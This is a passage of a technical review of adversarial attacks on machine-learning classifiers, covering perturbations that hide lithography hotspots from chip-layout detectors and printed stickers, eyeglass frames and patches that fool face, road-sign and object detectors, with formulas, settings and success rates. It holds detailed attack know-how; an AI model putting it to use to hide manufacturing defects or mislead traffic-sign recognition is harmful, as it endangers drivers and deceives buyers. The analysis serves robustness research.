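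The condition on conflicting pairs stops the attacker from choosing two shapes that are too close together. The list the algorithm builds contains no such pairs, so any selection from it satisfies the spacing rule and the condition is unnecessary.

This convenience narrows the search. Once the scan accepts a rectangle, that rectangle blocks its neighbours, even if one of them would have fooled the network more easily. The scan also checks new rectangles against the original assist features, including those the attack may later remove. The method can't shift an assist feature by a few nanometres, because the new position would overlap the old one.

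### Relaxing the problem

With 100 candidates there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible selections, so Yang and colleagues let each αᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. To keep it in that range, they write it as a sigmoid of an unrestricted number βᵢ:

αᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βᵢ))

They also replace the size of the perturbation with Σ αᵢ² to save computation. The candidates don't overlap, so the exact size is Σ αᵢ²aᵢ, where aᵢ is the area of candidate i in pixels. The simplification treats a rectangle of 1,600 pixels and one of 3,600 as equally large. Keeping the areas would have taken almost no extra computation.

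Finally, they move the condition on the score into the objective, with a weight λ:

L = Σ αᵢ² + λ f(X + Σ αᵢXᵢ)

and update both sets of variables in each iteration:

βᵢ ← βᵢ − (2αᵢ + λ ∂f/∂αᵢ) αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)

λ ← λ − f

In an ordinary Lagrangian method, such as Nishad and colleagues', the weight on a condition grows while the solution violates it, but in this attack λ shrinks while the network still detects a hotspot. Yang and colleagues note that the attack may stall if λ becomes too small, and recommend a large starting value. They use 100,000, and the score in their worked example starts at about 0.6, so λ hardly changes in the six iterations they allow.

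Every βᵢ starts at −10, which makes αᵢ about 0.000045, so the starting layout is almost identical to the original. If a candidate has a constant slope of ∂f/∂αᵢ = −0.5, the first update raises βᵢ to about −7.7 and the second raises it to about 14, where αᵢ is practically 1. If the slope is +0.5, αᵢ stays near 0. If βᵢ started at −20, the sigmoid would be so flat that six updates would move βᵢ by less than 0.001. In the slides for their talk, Yang and colleagues compare starting values of 0, −10 and −20 and stress that the choice matters.

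The term Σ αᵢ² has practically no influence with these settings. It contributes at most 2 to the slope, while the score contributes 50,000 in the example. The last step keeps the perturbation small. As soon as the grey, partly inserted layout fools the network, the method goes back to the original layout and makes the changes with the largest αᵢ in full, one at a time. It checks the prediction after each change and stops when the label flips. If it reaches the limit on changes before the label flips, the updates continue.

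By the chain rule, the group gradient ∂f/∂αᵢ is the sum of the pixel gradients inside candidate i, with the sign reversed for a removal. On the first update, the method therefore ranks insertions in the same way as Liu and colleagues' shortlist. Later updates compute the gradients with many candidates partly in place, so they can account to some extent for how shapes interact.

The method doesn't query the network about each candidate separately, though, which looks like a weakness in one of the slides' examples. The score starts at 0.6005 and falls to 0.4984 after one change, 0.0835 after two and −1.043 after three. The top-ranked change lowered the score by only 0.10, while the third lowered it by 1.13. If the third change had a similar effect alone, it would have fooled the network without the other two.

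### Results with up to three changes

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on four groups of 400 hotspot clips, using a detector trained on 34,356 clips. The detector was better than the networks in the earlier study and caught 83.94 per cent of the hotspots before the attack. The table shows how many it still caught after the attack and, in brackets, the share of previously caught hotspots that the attack hid.

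| Changes allowed | Group gradient method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.81% (26% hidden) | 73.44% (13% hidden) |
| 2 | 51.31% (39% hidden) | 64.13% (24% hidden) |
| 3 | 45.75% (45% hidden) | 56.06% (33% hidden) |

The group gradient method hid twice as many hotspots with one change and about 1.4 times as many with three. Yang and colleagues attribute this to better use of the gradients, but they don't report a run without removals, so the larger choice of changes may be the real reason. For a single insertion, Liu and colleagues' black-box attack tries every rectangle on the grid, so no use of gradients could improve on it there, yet it hid only about 18 per cent of hotspots from network A with one shape. The 26 per cent in the table comes from a different network, but the gap suggests that removals and freer placement contributed a good deal.

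With one change allowed, Yang and colleagues' method took 11.35 seconds per clip, against 7.83 for the earlier method, although they call theirs faster. Its running time depends mainly on the six updates and so grows little with the number of changes, whereas the earlier method repeats its search for every shape it adds.

They justify studying only white-box attacks by saying that adversarial examples transfer between models, but evidence from Liu and colleagues suggests otherwise for hotspot detectors.

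A later test casts doubt on how much the method gains from being allowed more changes. Pan, Chang and colleagues (2022) reimplemented it in *Robustify ML-Based Lithography Hotspot Detectors* on layouts from the same source, allowing up to 20 changes. The share of hotspots caught fell from 74.3 to 43.8 per cent, and the attack hid 40.8 per cent of those the detector had caught before the attack. That is slightly less than Yang and colleagues achieved with three changes, and far less than the 85.5 and 99.7 per cent that Liu and colleagues' white-box attack achieved with up to 20.

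The figures aren't directly comparable because the detectors and training data differed, and none of the three studies ran both methods with 20 changes on the same network. A plausible reason for the gap is that Liu and colleagues recompute the gradients and query 180 candidates after every insertion. The group gradient method instead adds changes from a short list in a fixed order, which may be a poor guide by the tenth change. On this evidence, the group gradient method is the better choice when only a few changes are acceptable, and the older attack is the safer test of whether a detector can be fooled at all.

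### When to repair and when to search

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) puts the difference between repair and search in two formulas. If A is an ordinary attack and R is the repair, the first approach returns

R(A(x))

The second looks for the input z that solves

maximise loss(z, y) subject to z ∈ C and distance(z, x) ≤ ε

where C is the permitted set. The classifier plays no part in R, so the repair can undo the attack. It can also push the result outside the norm budget, which then needs a separate check.

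Simonetto and colleagues tested repair by running PGD without the rules and then having a mathematical solver look for a legal input near each result, within the same norm budget. The solver found a legal input for only 2.43 per cent of loan applications, and none of these fooled the network. On network traffic, PGD fooled the network every time and the solver repaired every result, but none of the repaired inputs fooled the network. Their evolutionary search succeeded on nearly every input in both tasks. It starts from copies of the original input because these already obey the rules. Liu and colleagues' attack has the same advantage.

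CAPTIVE's repair did much better than this, and usually kept more than half of the drop in accuracy. A repair is most likely to work when it changes little of what the classifier responds to, which may have been true of Square Attack's solid blocks.

Some rules also allow only one way to fix a violation. If a loan's monthly instalment doesn't match its amount, interest rate and term, an attacker can recalculate the instalment. The attacks in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) repair only violations of this kind of rule, where one value must equal the result of a formula, so that one repair doesn't break another rule. Spacing violations can be fixed in several ways. If two assist features are too close at 30 nm apart, the attacker could move either one, shrink one or delete one, and each would change the hotspot score differently. The solver in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*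 (2021) changes values until the rules hold or the budget runs out, so a repair may fail only because the solver happened to try the wrong changes.

The timing of the repair also matters. Simonetto and colleagues' penalty method repairs the input after every gradient step, so the next step can recover some of the progress the repair undid. An attack that repairs the input only once, at the end, has no later step in which to recover it.

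Search is the better choice when the attacker can list or sample legal changes and query the classifier quickly. Hotspot detectors meet both conditions, because there are about 1,600 legal rectangles at each step and Liu and colleagues' timings imply roughly 50 milliseconds per query. Search would be impractical if each query needed a slow simulation, or if the rules were so complicated that finding even one legal change was hard. In those cases an attacker might have to start with an unrestricted attack, repair the result to satisfy the rules, and hope that it still fools the classifier.

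The two approaches can also work in sequence. The main attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* runs two gradient methods and then the computationally intensive evolutionary search. An attacker working on layouts could similarly start with the group gradient method and try every legal rectangle only on the clips where that method fails. A repaired layout that no longer fools the detector is also a reasonable starting point for a search restricted to legal shapes.

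Searching only among legal squares would remove the loss that repair causes in CAPTIVE, and Zargari and colleagues recognise this when they suggest building the rules into the attack. The designer could list the legal squares in each gate's open space and query a recogniser about them, but that recogniser would be a surrogate for the thief's. In the hotspot experiments, shapes chosen by searching against network A had no effect on network B, while CAPTIVE's repaired squares worked on several networks. A designer who switched to search would probably have to score every square on many different recognisers at once.

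## Perturbations that survive a printer and a camera

Unlike a vendor attacking a hotspot detector, someone who designs a sticker for a road sign cannot test it on the exact image the classifier will receive.

Ordinary perturbations are often too faint to survive a printer and a camera. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face-recognition network on every image they tried by changing the pixels of the face by an average of 1.7, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. When they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error per pixel was 22.9, about 13 times as large. However, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that some adversarial images still fooled a classifier even after being printed and photographed almost head-on with a phone.

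To make survival more likely, attackers add terms to the quantity they minimise. A full version looks like this:

average over i of J(f(xᵢ + M·δ), y*) + λ‖M·δ‖ + κ₁TV(δ) + κ₂NPS(δ)

Here J is the loss, which falls as the network f comes closer to predicting the attacker's chosen label y*. The images xᵢ show the object under different conditions, M is a mask, TV is total variation and NPS is the non-printability score. The weights λ, κ₁ and κ₂ set how much each term counts. Few attacks use every term.

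### The mask

The mask M is a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the image. Multiplying the perturbation by M, pixel by pixel, removes every change outside the region marked with ones. Sharif and colleagues used a mask shaped like eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5 per cent of a face image, or about 3,300 pixels. Because real glasses slip, the researchers also shifted the frames at random by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees in each iteration.

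Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, the later version of their road-sign study, shaped the mask like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing and ignoring. Its position affected how well the attack worked, so they chose the position in two steps:

1. Let the mask cover the whole sign and compute a perturbation with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change on a few areas. These are probably where the classifier is most vulnerable.
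2. Place a smaller mask over those areas and compute the perturbation again with an L2 penalty.

### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues define the non-printability score of a pixel with colour p as the product of its distances to all the colours in a printable set P:

NPS(p) = ∏ |p − q| over all q in P

A pixel's score is the product of its distances from the colours the printer can produce, and a perturbation's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0, 0, 0), white (1, 1, 1) and a dull red (0.7, 0.2, 0.2). Pure red (1, 0, 0) scores 1 × 1.41 × 0.41 = 0.58. A duller red, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), scores 0.81 × 1.29 × 0.17 = 0.18, and the printable red scores 0. Minimising the score therefore moves pure red towards the printable red.

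To find the printable set, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the RGB colour space and photographed it. This gave more than 10,000 distinct colours, too many to use in every iteration, so they reduced them to 30.

Because the score multiplies 30 distances together, a pixel can score near zero without being close to any printable colour. A pixel 0.6 away from every printable colour would be clearly unprintable, but its score would be 0.6³⁰, or about 0.0000002. With a long list of colours, the score mainly penalises extreme colours that are far from nearly all of them. The distance to the nearest printable colour would be a more direct measure.

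The score also doesn't account for colours that the printer can produce but gets wrong. Sharif and colleagues corrected these separately with a map from requested colours to printed ones. For example, if a requested brightness of 0.8 prints as 0.7, they would request 0.8 to get 0.7.

### Total variation

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ √((δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

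A patch of four by four pixels with its left half black and its right half white has a total variation of 4. If the same pixels are rearranged into a chequerboard, the total variation is 18.7. From twice the intended distance, each camera pixel might cover a two-by-two block of the patch. The chequerboard would then turn uniform grey, while the two halves would stay black and white.

Sharif and colleagues keep this sum low because cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, and because smooth patches look more natural.

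### Expectation over transformation

The term that deals with changing conditions is an average. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method expectation over transformation (EOT). They choose a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes of lighting, and look for the altered input x′ that solves

maximise E over t in T of [log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

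P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label after the transformation. LAB is a colour space in which distance roughly matches visible difference, so the second term limits the visible change in the transformed image. This matters if x is a texture and t(x) is a picture of an object wrapped in it.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the method estimates it:

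1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current design and run the results through the classifier.
3. Average the gradients, change the design slightly, and start again with new transformations.

The second step needs a gradient through the transformation. For a three-dimensional object in a fixed pose, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of the texture's pixels plus a constant, so the rendering of a texture x is Ax + b and its gradient is easy to calculate. The renderer must recompute A and b for each pose. To save time, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and replaced as few as eight of them per iteration.

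They attacked Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, with target labels chosen at random. For flat images, the transformations included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, scaling by 0.9 to 1.4, and small changes in brightness. Across 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random transformations, the classifier predicted the target 96.4 per cent of the time. For 200 simulated objects, which could face any direction, the rate was 83.4 per cent but varied widely between objects.

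Athalye and colleagues then made two objects with a colour 3D printer. They added printing errors to the distribution, letting each colour channel vary by up to 30 per cent and shift by up to 0.15. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it:

| Object and target | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

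Treating colour error as one more random condition requires no list of printable colours, and it works when the same printer gives different results each time, as Athalye and colleagues' printer did. But it probably requires a larger perturbation, and they expect that a better model of the printer would have allowed a smaller one. Wider distributions of conditions generally need larger perturbations, and the average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat images.

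Requiring one design to work under many conditions can reduce an attack's success more than requiring it to be printable. Shrestha and colleagues tested this in simulation with their vehicle decals, on a network that marks which pixels of an aerial image belong to a vehicle. When they designed a separate decal for each of 24 pictures, the network failed to locate the vehicle in all of them, whether or not the decals had to be printable. A single decal for all vehicles succeeded on 58.3 per cent of the pictures when its colours and patterns were unrestricted, and on 41.7 per cent when it had to be printable. The comparison is rough because the settings differed in other ways, and a decal made for one exact picture is not a practical attack.

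### Eyeglass frames and road signs

Sharif and colleagues combined total variation (weighted 0.15), the non-printability score (weighted 0.25) and an average over about 30 photographs of the wearer. They printed the frames on glossy paper for about 22 cents a pair and stuck them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in tests against two face-recognition networks.

When the aim was only to avoid recognition, the frames worked in 80 to 100 per cent of photographs. Four of the six attempts to impersonate a particular person worked in at least 87 per cent of photographs, but the other two worked in only about 16 per cent. One wearer needed larger frames to avoid recognition by the smaller network. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network associated glasses with this person because no one else in its training photographs wore them.

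Conditions were easy. The subjects stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. A road sign has to work at many distances and in daylight, and Eykholt and colleagues designed their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), for that. It minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E over xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The function Tᵢ transforms the perturbation to match the sign in image xᵢ, so if the sign is rotated, the sticker is rotated too. The objective has no total variation term. The non-printability score counts each distinct colour once, so a colour used for a single pixel counts as much as one that fills half the sticker.

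The images xᵢ include real photographs of signs taken from various distances and angles and in varied light, as well as images with artificially altered cropping and brightness. Eykholt and colleagues argue that purely artificial transformations, like those in EOT, can miss subtle physical effects. Their approach requires the attacker to take photographs first, and Athalye and colleagues object that it does not obviously extend to three-dimensional objects.

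Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves, with full access to both. LISA-CNN recognises 17 kinds of American sign with 91 per cent accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs plus American stop signs and is 95.7 per cent accurate. In the laboratory, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and up to 60 degrees off centre. For the drive-by tests, they filmed with a phone on a moving car, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier predicted the target label.

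| Altered sign | Classifier and target | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a printed poster | LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Right Turn poster, only the arrow altered | LISA-CNN, Stop | 73.3% | Not reported |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stop sign with black and white stickers | LISA-CNN, Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
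| Stop sign with black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN, Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti-like stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and worked in every position at 15 feet or more. The stickers made for GTSRB-CNN failed only in positions at an angle to the sign. An average over conditions can hide patterns like these, and a car approaching a sign passes through many distances in a few seconds.

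Eykholt and colleagues also made the attack easier by cropping each image by hand so that the sign filled it as it did in the images used to design the stickers. With partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70 per cent of cases for LISA-CNN and 60 per cent for GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave a wrong label of some kind in 90 and 100 per cent of cases respectively, which could be just as dangerous on a road. These tests do not show how well such stickers would work against commercial systems.

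### Why these terms do not guarantee success

The mask is the only term above that is as strict as a design rule check. It is that strict only in the digital file, because a person can still stick the print on slightly crooked.

The non-printability score and total variation are penalties, so the search can accept a violation if it helps the attack enough, as it can with a penalty on spacing. With Sharif and colleagues' weight of 0.25, using pure red for one pixel in the three-colour example adds a penalty of about 0.15. If that pixel lowers the classifier's loss by 0.2, the search will keep it, and the printer will substitute another colour. Similarly, a lone white pixel in a black area adds 3.4 to the total variation, and the search may keep it even though a minimum-width rule would forbid it.

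Averages have a different weakness, in that high probabilities from most viewpoints can outweigh failure from one. Suppose one design gives the target label a probability of 95 per cent from nine viewpoints and 1 per cent from a tenth, while another gives it 55 per cent from all ten. The average log-probability is −0.51 for the first and −0.60 for the second, so the first scores higher under EOT, even though only the second would make the classifier output the target label from every viewpoint.

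The average also covers only the conditions the attacker included. Athalye and colleagues say that EOT gives no guarantees outside the chosen distribution, and that a distribution can be too wide for any design to work. For example, no perturbation could survive a transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value.

Shrestha and colleagues replaced two of the penalties with strict limits. On their printed chart of 216 colours, the typical colour was off by 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were 46 per cent less vivid than the requested ones. While optimising the decal, they therefore blurred away detail too fine for the camera and moved every pixel to the nearest colour that the printer had actually produced.

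Limiting the colours in this way did not always weaken the attack. In simulation, decals restricted to the measured colours had a success rate of 77.5 per cent on one network, against 65.5 for decals restricted to an evenly spaced set of digital colours. On another network they did worse, with 43.4 per cent against 55.3. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and similar vividness had success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 per cent, so the particular hues seem to matter, though nobody knows why.

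Even with exact colours, the printed decal did not fool a detector in the main test. Shrestha and colleagues stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, at distances equivalent to the altitudes in their simulation. The detector found the vehicle every time. With so few photographs, the decal's true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent. The simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the test can't show whether printing weakened the decal.

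By the same arithmetic, if the 15 laboratory photographs of a stop sign were independent trials, 15 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 per cent.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) found that EOT with changes of viewpoint greatly widened the range of views from which a patch worked, while the non-printability score and total variation terms hardly affected that range.

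### Imperceptible changes, with the printer in the loop

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), Xu, Szyller and colleagues kept the perturbation within a small L-infinity budget by using the real printer and camera at every step. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes an earlier approach that optimises the perturbation on digital images paired with photographs of them.

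Let d(x + δ) be the photograph of a printed image. To improve δ, the attacker needs to know how each pixel of the file affects the classifier's loss, but nobody can differentiate through a printer. Xu and colleagues use a trick called a straight-through estimator:

1. Print the current image, photograph it and crop the photograph.
2. Run the photograph through the classifier and calculate the gradient of the loss for each of its pixels.
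3. Apply that gradient directly to the corresponding pixels of the file, as if the printer and camera had changed nothing.
4. Print the new image and repeat.

The attack models the photograph as x + δ + C, where C is the difference between the photograph and the file, and treats C as a constant when calculating the gradient. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in the file and 0.42 in the photograph, so C is −0.08. If the gradient shows that brightening the pixel would raise the loss, the attack brightens it in the file, and the next print shows the actual effect.

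The gradient is only approximate, but the attack, PGD, needs only its sign. Brightening a pixel in the file normally brightens it in the photograph too, so the sign is usually right. It may be wrong if the cropping is off by a pixel, and a change has no effect if the printer has already reached its darkest or brightest value.

The method needs no non-printability score. If the printer replaces a colour, the replacement appears in the photograph and affects the loss straight away.

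Xu and colleagues tested it on six ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier, an office laser printer and an iPhone. The table shows how many of the six images the classifier still got right after 12 steps of PGD. Without perturbation, it got five right, both in the digital files and in the photographs of the prints.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary PGD: file | Ordinary PGD: photograph | PGD with printer in loop: file | PGD with printer in loop: photograph |
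|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Ordinary PGD fooled the classifier completely when it read the images from the file, but printing them removed about half of the effect. With the printer in the loop, a change of at most 4/255 was enough to fool the classifier on every photograph. Those perturbations were so specific to that printer and camera that the classifier got half of the same images right when it read them from the file.

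The evidence is thin. The experiment tested only six images, and the classifier misclassified one of them even before it was altered. It used 113 printouts and 113 photographs, exactly enough for the unaltered images and every step of every attack. Each result therefore rests on one photograph of one print, taken from one angle. Xu and colleagues suggest combining their method with EOT to handle changing conditions, but leave this to future work. The combined attack would be slow, because the attacker would need photographs under many conditions at each step.

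They also made patches to mislead an object detector, but tested these only in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulator's renderer replaced the printer and camera, and they used a simpler renderer to compute the gradient. On 20 scenes, changes of at most 8/255 lowered the detector's average precision, a score out of 100, from 43.3 to 4.2. An ordinary attack with no limit on the changes lowered it only to 38.7. The only real-world evidence for imperceptible changes therefore comes from the six photographs.

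### Patches built from clusters

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, address the loss of fine patterns at a distance. Penalising total variation discourages such patterns but still allows gradual colour changes everywhere. Bagley and colleagues instead build the patch from superpixels, which are areas of flat colour with sharp edges.

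Bagley and colleagues use SLIC, a standard algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, and give every pixel in a group the group's average colour. Earlier attacks ran SLIC once, before optimisation, so the groups kept their shape. Bagley and colleagues run it in every iteration, so the groups can change shape as the attack progresses.

This requires a gradient through the grouping. While the groups stay fixed, the gradient is simple to compute, because raising one pixel in a group of n by 1 raises the group's average by 1/n. If the loss has gradients of −1, −3, 0 and 0 at the four averaged pixels of a group, each original pixel gets the average gradient, −1, and all four change by the same amount. A pixel near a group's edge can still move to a neighboring group when SLIC runs again.

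The attack targets YOLOv2, a detector that finds people in images. It minimises the detector's highest confidence that it has found an object, plus 2.5 times the total variation. The table shows the detector's average precision on a standard set of photographs, with digital patches pasted onto the people. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
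| Random noise | 92.2 |
| Older patch, with non-printability score | 25.0 |
| Older patch, without it | 44.6 |
| Clusters applied only after optimisation | 30.6 |
| Clusters during optimisation, 4,000 groups | 22.2 |
| Clusters during optimisation, 3,600 groups | 16.3 |

Applying the clusters afterwards gave a weaker patch than the older method, while applying them during optimisation gave a stronger one. Hotspot attacks and CAPTIVE's repair suggest that design rules, too, are better applied during optimisation than afterwards. Part of the stronger patch's lead may be luck, however, because Bagley and colleagues tried many combinations of settings for their own patches and don't explain how they picked these two.

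They left out the non-printability score because they showed the patches on a screen in their physical tests. That is a much narrower reason than Xu and colleagues have, and it doesn't show that printed patches don't need the score. The older patch was weaker without it, even in the digital test, where colour printability makes no difference. With only one patch of each kind, the difference could be chance variation between runs.

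For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues put the screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. This kept the pose, position and lighting the same for every patch, which is hard to do with real people and paper patches. The cluster patches lowered the detector's confidence more than the older patch at most distances and angles, but the results jumped sharply from one distance to the next. On real people who moved and turned, both kinds of patch failed in most positions. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on detectors other than YOLOv2, but found the results too poor to report.

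## Checking that a perturbation obeys the rules and still has its effect

Bagley and colleagues' patches did well on digital photographs but failed in most positions on real people. A high digital score is therefore not enough. Before calling a perturbation a successful adversarial example, someone has to check five things, and it makes sense to check them in this order:

| Check | Chip layout | Printed object | What failure looks like |
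|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are met | DRC | Comparison with the mask and the printer's colours | A gap of 39 nm where the rule requires 40; a decal that spans two panels |
| Function is preserved | LVS | Ordinary use | Two wires short-circuit; the wearer can't see through the glasses |
| The true label is unchanged | Lithography simulation | Asking people what they see | The hotspot now prints correctly; drivers can't read the sign |
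| The change survives manufacture | Microscope image of the chip | Photograph of the print | Small squares vanish; colours fade |
| The model errs on what the sensor records | Classifier run on that image | Classifier run on that photograph | The model is right, or it errs without the perturbation too |

The checks are ordered partly by effort. DRC and LVS both need the layout file, along with the foundry's rules for DRC and the schematic of the intended circuit for LVS. Standard software can run both, whereas simulating the lithography is slow and making a chip is slower. The model comes last because its real input doesn't exist until a sensor has recorded the finished object. A hotspot detector is simpler to test because it reads the layout file, so the attacker only has to run it on the final version. CAPTIVE's squares have to pass all five checks, but Zargari and colleagues left LVS for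 future work.

The verified success rate is the share of all attempts that fool the model, obey the rules and keep the true label, with each point checked. It is also a product:

P(fools the model) × P(legal, if it fools the model) × P(same true label, if it does both)

Each factor after the first has to be measured on only the inputs that passed the earlier checks. If 90 per cent of all outputs fool the model and 90 per cent are legal, the share that do both could be anywhere from 80 to 90 per cent.

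### When the attack repairs the hotspot

An added assist feature can repair a hotspot instead of hiding it. To check for this, Liu and colleagues ran lithography simulations on the layouts that had fooled each network, using the same settings as when they labeled the original clips. The last row below combines their two results.

| | White-box, A | White-box, B | Black-box, A | Black-box, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
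| Fooled the network | 99.7% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 93.3% |
| Still hotspots, out of those | 84.4% | 77.4% | 86.7% | 77.9% |
| Verified success | 84.1% | 66.2% | 86.4% | 72.7% |

For the white-box attack, the product is 0.997 × 0.844 = 0.841 on network A and 0.855 × 0.774 = 0.662 on network B. Out of 500 hotspots, about 420 evaded network A and 331 evaded network B while remaining defective. The product doesn't include a factor for rule compliance because the search discards every rectangle that breaks a rule, but a separate DRC run would still catch mistakes in the attack's code.

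A direct count on other layouts gives nearly the same result for network A. When Liu and colleagues attacked the 2,070 training hotspots that the network had detected, 1,725 of the altered layouts (83.3 per cent) fooled it and were still hotspots in simulation.

Repairs were more common where the attack added more shapes. They made up 13 per cent of the successes in the runs that added 4.1 shapes on average, and 23 per cent in the runs that added 8.3. This would make sense if every added shape has some chance of improving the print, but the pattern is based on only four averages, from two networks. The black-box figures are also less certain because they come from 150 clips. For network B, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the black-box attack's lead over the white-box attack could be due to chance.

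The vendor only wants the block to pass, so a repaired clip does it no harm. The buyer cares how many defective clips pass. Without an attack, network A misses 29 of every 100 hotspots. The white-box attack repairs about 11 of the other 71 and hides about 60, so about 89 defective clips pass instead of 29.

The simulations also show that among the layouts that were still hotspots, some had fewer defects than before, some had the same number, and some had more because of the new shapes. Since one bad edge is enough to make a clip a hotspot, an attack could fix three bad edges out of four without changing the label, or change it by moving one edge from 2.1 to 1.9 nanometres out of place. Publishing how far each edge is out of place, as well as the labels, would let readers tell real repairs from borderline ones.

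The verified success rate for the public contest dataset is unknown because Liu and colleagues could not simulate those clips. They argue that such small changes are unlikely to have fixed the hotspots. But in the clips they could simulate, shapes that covered far less area fixed the hotspot in 13 to 23 per cent of successful attacks.

Some attacks avoid re-simulation by allowing only changes that cannot affect the right answer. Holtz and Cheng (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, attacked networks that predict where a chip's wiring will be too crowded. A program called a global router divides the chip into tiles and plans how many wires cross from each tile to the next. Its plan doesn't depend on where a cell (a small ready-made circuit block) sits within its tile. The attack moves a few cells only within their tiles, so the true congestion stays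 the same.

Moving 1 per cent of the cells cut one network's overall congestion score from 0.010 to 0.0012, while random noise raised it to 0.012. But the guarantee covers only the global plan. Holtz and Cheng limit how many cells move and how far, but they don't prevent cells from overlapping. The true label doesn't change, but the layout would still need a design rule check.

### Separating the pattern's effect from everything else

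For printed objects, the true label is whatever people see. A stop sign with stickers is still a stop sign if drivers read it as one, and researchers can check this by asking them. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides tools for large studies with human raters and reports one with 346 participants, in which six attacks all failed to produce imperceptible changes. But the participants judged whether the images looked real, not what the images showed. A stop sign covered in garish stickers may look odd and still be readable, while a skilful edit could turn a stop sign into a convincing picture of another sign.

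A perturbation can lose most of its effect when it is manufactured. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90, a loss of about three quarters of the effect. Pixel values also varied over short periods even in controlled conditions, so a single photograph is weak evidence of a patch's effect.

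Tests on scale models also leave out some real conditions. Shrestha and colleagues argue that their model vehicles appear as large to the camera as real ones would, but that the tests do not reproduce how a full-size surface reflects light, the air between camera and vehicle, or the motion of the aircraft.

If the model errs on the photograph, the cause may be something other than the adversarial pattern. Shrestha and colleagues' controls suggest that, for aerial detection, much of the success that papers report comes from putting any object the size of the patch on the vehicle. Bagley and colleagues' digital tests show the same problem on DETR, a detector they had not used to design their patches. One of their patches lowered DETR's average precision by 51 points, from 100 to 48.9, but a patch of random noise lowered it by 22 points, to 77.7.

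Difficult views are another source of error. In Bagley and colleagues' physical tests, the detector became less confident with distance even when the screen was blank. Yuan and Zhang correct for this with attack gain, the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. If a detector misses a distant sign in 30 per cent of clean views and 50 per cent of patched ones, the gain is 20 percentage points. Attack gain still includes failures caused by the patch simply covering part of the sign, so a test also needs a harmless patch of the same size for comparison.

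### Benchmarks built on real photographs

The most direct test is to print patches and photograph them. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) had 20 volunteers take 1,011 phone pictures of 60 printed patches in public places. Each patch was 10 inches (25 centimetres) across and was meant to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase.

Nobody had labelled the other objects in the photographs, so Braunegg and colleagues needed a rule for which detections to attribute to the patch. They counted a detection if its box overlapped the patch enough and the detector's confidence was above 0.3. They ignored boxes more than twice the size of the patch, because otherwise they might count a correctly detected bench as an effect of the patch lying on it.

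The table shows how often each detector reported something at the patch, for patches designed on that same detector.

| Detector | Chosen object: digital | Chosen object: photographed | Any object: digital | Any object: photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
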